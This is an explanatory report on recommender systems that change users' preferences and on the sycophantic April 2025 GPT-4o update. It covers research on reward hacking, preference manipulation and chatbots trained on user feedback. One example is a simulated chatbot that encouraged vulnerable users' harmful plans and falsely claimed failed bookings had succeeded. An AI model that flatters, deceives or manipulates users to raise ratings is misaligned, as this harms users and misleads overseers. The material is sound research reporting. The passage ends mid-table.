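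Suppose a woman joins a video site to watch woodworking and dislikes political commentary. The site shows her mostly commentary for a year, and she comes to enjoy it. The table gives invented values per video and totals for two ten-video feeds. The woodworking feed has eight woodworking videos and two commentary videos, and the commentary feed has the reverse.

| Her preferences | One woodworking video | One commentary video | Woodworking feed | Commentary feed | Gain from commentary feed |
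|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | −1 | 22 | −2 | −24 |
| After | 1 | 4 | 16 | 34 | +18 |

Now suppose clicks, converted to the same units, favour the commentary feed by 10. They overstate that feed's benefit by 34 if we judge by her earlier preferences and understate it by 8 if we judge by her later ones. The gap between the proxy and the objective changes sign even though the feeds and the metric are the same.

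The Twitter audit surveyed people in 2023, seven years after Twitter began ranking feeds, so it may have recorded preferences that the ranking had already changed.

### Systems that gain by changing their users

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modeling people better or by making them more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning algorithm will make people more predictable. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would raise the algorithm's score but the algorithm does not learn to do so. For example, a news recommender trained only on the current click can't learn that showing an article today will make the reader easier to predict tomorrow.

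In one test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent trained to maximize only its current-round score should never cooperate, and with ordinary training agents almost never did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Agents now often cooperated. Each agent still learned only from the current round, but those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when agents were selected for copying, so cooperation spread.

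Krueger and colleagues also built a simple simulated news site. Showing a reader an article always raised their interest in its topic, and readers came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. This extra drift appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. As with the larger networks in Pan's traffic simulator, only the more capable systems raised their scores in an unintended way.

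The researchers built the drift into their simulator, so the result shows that selection can amplify a shift, not that real readers change in this way. But companies also apply selection when they use A/B tests to choose between versions of a feed. A version that has made its users easier to engage by the end of the test has an advantage, even if engineers train every version only to predict the next click.

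One remedy is to rotate the agents among several copies of the environment, so that an agent that changes its users moves to another copy before it can benefit. Krueger and colleagues found that this largely worked in the game but not on the simulated news site.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating a recommender's effect on people's preferences before a company launches it. They train a neural network on records of what people saw and chose to infer each person's changing preferences, and check it by how well it predicts the next choice. They then let a new recommender serve simulated people based on the network, and track how their preferences change.

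They chose two reference points that they considered fairly safe, rather than trying to define a harmful shift. The first is the preferences people started with, and the second is the preferences people would develop if they saw a random selection of items. The penalised recommender has to choose items that people would value under both of these as well as under their current preferences.

The test used simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew. These users partly adapted their tastes to what they expected the feed to offer. Some tastes made their choices more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, judged in three ways.

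| Judged by | Recommender that considers only the next choice | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest on the preferences users had at the time but slightly below zero on their initial ones, much as in the woodworking example. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised version's better scores in the last two rows are expected, because the researchers trained it on all three measures. They also designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain by shifting preferences, which may not be true of every real platform.

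A company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers repeated the exercise using only the network's estimates. Training on simulated people worked almost as well. When the researchers used the network to audit the recommenders, it ranked them correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalised long-term recommender was far too high. It put that recommender's value, judged by people's initial preferences, at 1.28, when the true figure was slightly negative, at −0.08.

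### Political attitudes on Facebook, Instagram and X

Field experiments have mostly looked for changes in political attitudes, which are related to what people want from a feed. But someone can change their mind about a war and still want the same posts.

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

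The experiment tested only what happens when people stop using an algorithm they have already used for years, so it doesn't show that ranking has no effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues tested both directions in their seven-week experiment on X. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so random assignment turned the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

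| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| All policy and news attitudes (plus means more conservative) | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD, not significant |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Share following a conservative account | 8.0% → 11.7% | No significant effect |

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's views to the right. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

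Turning the algorithm off did not move people back to the left. That half of the experiment had about three times as many people and a margin of error of roughly ±0.04 SD, so a reversal as large as the original effect (−0.12 SD) would have been clear.

However, nobody in the experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off. The two results come from different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed may have been easier to influence. The groups differed in age, education and how often they used X. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but differences in personality could still explain it.

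The effect probably lasted because of the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people followed those activists, whose posts would then also appear in the chronological feed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who never switched. If the same thing happened on Facebook, it would help explain why turning the algorithm off there had no effect.

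A chronological feed is a poor guide to what users would want without an algorithm, since an algorithm may have helped choose the accounts in it. But a new follow doesn't prove that a user's preferences changed, because some people may have been interested in such accounts all along and not known about them.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues kept X's selection of posts and changed only the order. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and a browser tool moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. According to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer toward the opposing party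 on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points cooler.

Ranking can therefore affect hostility between parties, even though switching X's whole algorithm on or off had no measurable effect on it. Piccardi's team targeted the posts most likely to affect hostility, while switching between the feeds changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. The experiment lasted ten days, which is too short to tell whether the effect would grow with longer exposure or fade as people got used to the new feed.

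These experiments show that a feed can change its users, but they don't show that it does so because the changed users are easier to satisfy. To test that, researchers would have to measure what people want from a feed before and after the change, and check whether the algorithm is more likely to cause shifts that raise its score.

### Did YouTube lead people to extreme videos?

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She had noticed that it seemed to recommend increasingly extreme versions of whatever she watched, going from Trump rallies to white supremacist rants and from jogging to ultramarathons. Researchers studying badly specified rewards shared the general worry. Krueger and colleagues, for instance, cited earlier work linking feedback between a feed and its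 audience to filter bubbles and radicalisation.

Early studies seemed to support the claim. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) found seven studies of routes to extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender. But much of this evidence could not separate the recommender's influence from viewers' own interests. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues give the example of an influential study by Ribeiro and colleagues, which covered 349 channels and nearly six million commenters. People who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones, but they might have looked for those channels themselves rather than followed recommendations to them.

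In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube and what it recommended to them from July to December 2020. Most views of "alternative" and extremist channels came from a small group who had expressed strong racial and gender resentment in surveys. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Among people who did not subscribe to any such channel, only 3% watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it.

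That is good evidence that YouTube was not leading large numbers of people to these channels in late 2020, but much weaker evidence about 2018. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and reported that watch time from recommendations of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation then fell by 50%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the people most at risk may already have been radicalised by then.

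Earlier recommendations could have led people to subscribe, just as X's algorithm led users to follow new accounts. Someone who discovered an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed to it would appear in the 2020 data as a person who had sought it out.

Automated accounts avoid this problem because researchers control their history. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon and colleagues (2023) measured how the political slant of recommendations changed as such accounts followed them from video to video. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average slant moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing accounts.

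In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. When accounts with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon became moderate too.

Liu and colleagues tested people, because automated accounts have no opinions to change. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on 8,883 people in total. In three of the experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four real YouTube recommendations. For one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video. For the other group, the four were evenly split between the two sides.

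The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often. But people choosing at random would have shifted by about as much, because the site offered them fewer liberal videos, so a change in taste isn't needed to explain the result.

Attitudes barely changed. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only two shifts were significant, one of 0.03 among conservatives and one of 0.05 among some moderates, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos themselves, in sequences that either grew steadily more extreme or stayed equally extreme throughout. This made no difference to people's views.

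Liu and colleagues note that a session of about 23 minutes can't reveal the effect of months of viewing, and that their samples could have missed a small, susceptible group. Tufekci's claim was about long exposure, so they have not refuted it. But the evidence since 2019 mainly suggests that people who watch extreme videos already wanted them, and the recommender she criticised can't be tested because it no longer exists.

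### Which preferences should count?

Better measurement would not settle what a recommender should aim for when preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In a standard decision process, taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s′* earns a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). They add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and an action can change θ as well as *s*. The same action may earn a different reward under each θ, and the mathematics does not determine which θ to use.

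In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one earns −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and each later one earns +100. If showing him nothing earns 0, a system that always shows him conspiracies for *H* steps earns

−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

This is positive from the third step on, so any system that plans at least three steps ahead and adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him. The researchers prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could before, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by causing the change.

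If a recommender can change what people want, the case for long-term metrics is more complicated. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but erodes trust later, so a longer horizon discourages it, which was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead. But a longer horizon also gives a system more time to improve its results by changing what its users want.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a cost to each.

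| Objective | Which preferences count | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | Rules out helping people improve on that path, and can still push them off it |
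| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave almost nothing the system can do |
| Myopic reward | Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") | All of them, each of which must rate the system at least as good as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

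**Initial preferences.** Judging a feed by what people wanted when they joined would protect the woodworker from a year of commentary. But people often change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that followed his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them. Satisfying an initial preference can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

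If we judge a recommender by users' later preferences, any influence passes the test if it works well enough, however dishonest it is. This is a problem even though it seems natural to trust the person who has experienced the result. Users' attachment to GPT-4o raises the same issue for chatbots. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than reminding her of her goal. She ends up content with her fast food. The assistant did well by her final preferences, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

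A recommender based on **endorsement on reflection** aims to serve the preferences a person would have if they were well informed and had thought carefully. This would let it support changes such as recovery from an addiction without approving every change it can cause. But nobody can survey that ideal person, so someone has to guess what they would want, and a company has a reason to guess that they would want its product. Kleinberg's model of impulsive and reflective selves avoids this problem by treating the reflective self's values as fixed, but a feed might change those too.

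A designer can try to remove a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences, instead of choosing which preferences it should serve. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this from rewarding a system for keeping preferences the same, which would discourage it from showing people a good argument. A recommender can still influence people without that incentive. In Carroll's 2022 simulation, even the recommender that considered only the next choice changed users' preferences, though less than the long-term one did. A ban on influence would also need a neutral alternative for comparison, but a chronological feed, a random feed and no feed would each lead to different preferences.

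The ParetoUD objective requires no judgement about which influences are legitimate. If the alternative is the woodworking feed, the objective rules out the commentary feed, because that feed scores 24 units worse under the woman's earlier preferences. But the same numbers could apply to someone who hated running at first and came to love it, and the objective would also stop a system from getting that person to run.

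## What went wrong in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o?

Chatbot companies also collect reactions from users, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each answer. In April 2025 OpenAI used these reactions as one signal in training an update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

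OpenAI thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. An experiment at Meta makes that more plausible, but OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test that separates their effects.

### How OpenAI trains and approves an update

A week after the rollout, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people or by existing models. They then train it with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate its answers.

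Each signal measures a different quality of an answer, such as whether it is correct, helpful or safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), or whether users like it. OpenAI weights each signal, and the weights matter most when the signals disagree. Engineers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model and check the result.

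| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Expert "vibe checks" | Whether the model feels helpful and respectful in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
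| A/B tests | Thumbs, choices between two answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it.

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users both as a new reward signal in training the update and as a measure in the A/B tests that compared the new model with the old one. The good test result was therefore not independent evidence that the new model was better, because OpenAI was judging it partly by the kind of feedback it had been trained to earn.

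OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It has not said what that signal was. It is also unclear how much influence thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback had before the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the week of the rollback, OpenAI said it already used this feedback to shape its models, so the April signal may have added to an existing influence.

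### How a small change in weights can change the answer

OpenAI has not published its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose training uses only the primary signal and thumbs, and a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs. A flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the combined scores are

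frank: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.7 − 0.2*w*

flattering: 0.4(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.4 + 0.5*w*

The two scores are equal when 0.7*w* = 0.3, at a weight of about 0.43. Raising the weight from 0.42 to 0.44 changes each score by at most 0.01, but the flattering answer then scores higher.

The more strongly training optimises for the score, the more the model favours high-scoring answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which the probability of each answer after training is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β measures the optimisation pressure. The table assumes that the frank and flattering answers were equally likely before training.

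| Weight on thumbs | Frank score | Flattering score | Flattering answers, weak pressure (β = 5) | Flattering answers, strong pressure (β = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.630 | 0.575 | 43% | 6% |
| 0.40 | 0.620 | 0.600 | 48% | 27% |
| 0.45 | 0.610 | 0.625 | 52% | 68% |
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 56% | 92% |

The weight hardly matters under weak pressure, but under strong pressure, raising it from 0.40 to 0.45 turns a mostly frank model into a mostly flattering one. This switch would happen at different weights for other questions, so flattery across all of ChatGPT would rise more gradually than it does for this one.

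The example also shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together, as OpenAI suspects happened. Suppose the weight on thumbs starts at 0.36, and two proposed changes would each in effect raise it by 0.05. The frank answer still scores higher with either change alone, but both together bring the weight to 0.46, and the flattering answer then scores higher. Under strong pressure, flattery rises from 8% of answers to 34% with one change and 75% with two. A test that counted flattering answers would have detected the increase after the first change, but OpenAI had no such test in its launch process.

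Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. At a weight of 0.50, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, so the correction would subtract 0.05 from its score. To apply the correction, a company needs software that reliably detects when an answer endorses a user's mistake, and a model under strong training pressure may learn to exploit that software's errors too.

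### From rollout to rollback

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH did best in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

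Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, was less happy with HH. One member said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

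OpenAI launched HH anyway because the users who had tried it responded well. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day, when chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users began complaining almost immediately. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that they spent the weekend posting examples of the chatbot's excessive enthusiasm. Some were silly, such as its comment that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential", but others were worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

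Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The developer and blogger Simon Willison compared the two versions and quoted a new instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" (Willison, 2025). On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests and the complaints don't necessarily contradict each other. People who complain in public are not a random sample of users, and most users may have liked HH or not noticed a difference. OpenAI has published no survey of how the update affected its users, so how far their ratings differed from the benefit they got is unknown. Later experiments have measured how sycophantic answers affect people.

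HH's higher return rate is weaker evidence of quality than return visits were for Bing, because people may come back to a chatbot that praises them. A longer A/B test might have shown users tiring of the praise, but the published accounts don't say how long the test ran or how much the return rate rose.

The rollback did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI returned to a late-March version called GG. Altman seemed to consider that version sycophantic too, since he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less validating model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but some users were still campaigning to save it in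 October, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But it still wanted people to use ChatGPT more, and in October 2025 a staff memo set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. Two months later, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, described the "code red" that Altman had declared to improve ChatGPT. According to *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* (Tangermann), the Journal reported that Altman's memo called for "better use of user signals". He also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer.

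Tangermann concludes that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. The memo doesn't establish that, because "better use" could mean correcting for people's preference for flattery. The memo does show that OpenAI had not given up on user feedback after the April episode.

### Was the thumbs signal the cause?

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data, among other things. The rollback reversed all these changes at once, so it can't show which one mattered. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same model again without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and compare the two. It has not published such a comparison. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had released only high-level summaries and had not arranged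 independent verification.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are firmer, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that they had put too much weight on conversations users liked. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, similarly wrote on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. These accounts support the explanation based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, but they all come from inside OpenAI and none includes a measurement.

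The system prompt is a less likely cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and people suspected an instruction to match the user's "vibe". Willison adds that OpenAI later ruled out that phrase, which other observers said had been in the prompt for much longer. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that OpenAI had changed the model itself as well as its instructions. The Sunday-night edit reduced the problem, but that doesn't show the original prompt caused it, because an instruction not to flatter people can restrain a model whatever made it flattering.

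Memory may have made some cases worse. OpenAI says it has seen this happen but has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

The A/B tests could also have contributed by selecting the version that flattered users most, even if no version had been trained on thumbs data. In that case, removing the thumbs signal from training would solve only part of the problem. GG's flattery is another reason for doubt. It came before the April update, so the new reward signal can't explain it, although earlier use of thumbs data might.

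There is better evidence that optimising for people's ratings can produce sycophancy in general. Shapira and colleagues used questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers applied best-of-*n* to ordinary replies, a larger *n* increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward already favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

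Those reward models did not learn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT users, which may be more biased. Paid raters often judge replies to somebody else's question, whereas ChatGPT users rate replies to their own questions, which may contain their own opinions or business plans. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes a reward based on user ratings more sycophantic, and Interconnects makes the same argument, but neither tested it.

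More evidence from OpenAI may come out. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company on 12 June 2026 for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects.

### Three weights at Meta

Meta has published the kind of comparison that is missing for GPT-4o. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a "love" reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them optimised for love reactions, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of love reactions.

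They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on this reward. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on love | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
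| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Since only the weight differed, it must have caused the changes. The loss of helpfulness also grew faster than the gain in love reactions. The first 9.7% increase in love reactions came with a 4% loss of helpfulness, while the next 18 percentage points came with a further loss of 12 points. The 9.7% figure is uncertain because users give love reactions to only about one message in a thousand, and the margin of error runs from about 1% to 19%.

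Training on love reactions made the chatbot more cheerful and taught it to say goodbye. People often give a love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. When love reactions had the highest weight in training, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

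HH had nearly the opposite fault, since its testers found it too eager to keep people talking. A model trained on user reactions may learn any habit that tends to accompany the reaction, and which ones it learns depends on when and why people press the button. Han and colleagues showed that a modest weight on user reactions can change a live chatbot's personality, even with other rewards in place to restrain it. They did not measure sycophancy, so their results don't show that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data made GPT-4o flattering.

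The change was also less abrupt than in the invented example. The researchers noticed repeated goodbyes only at the highest weight, but the share of replies containing "bye" had already almost tripled at the lower weight. Three weights are too few to rule out a threshold, and these results cover only one habit.

Meta's evidence is also limited because the helpfulness score came from a reward model used in the training, so it compares one proxy with another. Han and colleagues did find that new users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But this comparison between users can't show whether training a chatbot to collect hearts would make more users stay.

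### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the GPT-4o update, tested the same basic idea in simulation. The researchers started with a small Llama model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained the Llama model toward replies with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

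| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to use drugs, steal or be violent | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and having a good experience | To leave out the drawbacks |
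| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies, which is unrealistic for the therapy chats. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users reward good advice, and left a minority who could be persuaded by bad advice. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them from background details, such as signs that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The targeting persisted when the researchers used details that did not reveal gullibility.

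Nobody knows what share of real users would reward a chatbot for harmful advice. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in April 2025, so 2% would have been 10 million. But in the experiment, the researchers chose the simulated users' preferences and rewarded the chatbot mainly for pleasing them. OpenAI also rewarded accuracy and safety, which discouraged harmful advice more strongly. The experiment shows what training can do with exploitable feedback, but it doesn't measure how often real feedback is exploitable.

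Two remedies worked less well than expected. Adding standard safety examples had little effect in the therapy chats, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it led the chatbot to steer people away from making a booking, a subtler tactic than lying about the booking.

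Ordinary tests would also have missed much of the harm. Models that had learned to exploit users often scored no worse than the original on standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of the therapy users were exploitable, they scored the same. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. Such tests could catch a model like HH, whose flattery many users noticed within a weekend, but to catch a model that flattered only a few users, they would need to include users like those few.

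## Do the chatbot answers people rate highly also serve them well?

OpenAI could see that users liked its April update, but not whether it was good for them. Other researchers have measured both user approval and benefit for agreeable or affectionate chatbots. People usually rate these chatbots higher and want to use them again, but measures of benefit show no gain or a small loss. The size of the measured loss depends heavily on what the researchers compared the flattery with.

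### How much do raters reward agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to find out whether chatbots flatter users because the people who rate answers prefer it. It used a public data set from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in which paid workers picked the more helpful of two replies. A simple model using 23 features of each pair predicted the workers' choice correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, raters preferred the reply that matched the user's beliefs.

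But agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid. It reexamined the Anthropic data and added two other sets, one from Chatbot Arena, the voting site behind the LM Arena leaderboard, and the other, Community Alignment, from raters in five countries. The last two columns of the table show the more agreeable reply's lead in percentage points.

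| Data set | Raters chose the more agreeable reply | Raters chose the less agreeable reply | Lead when a factual claim was valid | Lead when a moral claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, the two replies were equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, Anthropic's raters chose it about 59% of the time, mostly where agreement was warranted. Chatbot Arena's voters, the exception, favoured agreement even more when the user was morally in the wrong, so a model trained on their votes would learn to excuse users for wrongdoing.

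Preference training may also matter less than the 2023 work suggested. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy at each stage of training. On average, the models were already as sycophantic as the finished versions after learning from example answers, before any preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Developers often use older chatbots to write example answers, so the models may have learned some of this sycophancy from those chatbots. The study didn't test a reward based on live users' ratings, the kind OpenAI added in April 2025.

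### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how people rated chatbot answers and how the answers affected those same people. They first gave 11 chatbots 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer at fault in every post, but on average the chatbots cleared the writer in 51% of cases.

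In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of such a post and read an AI answer that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how people who got the flattering version differed from the others, in points on a scale from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

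| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
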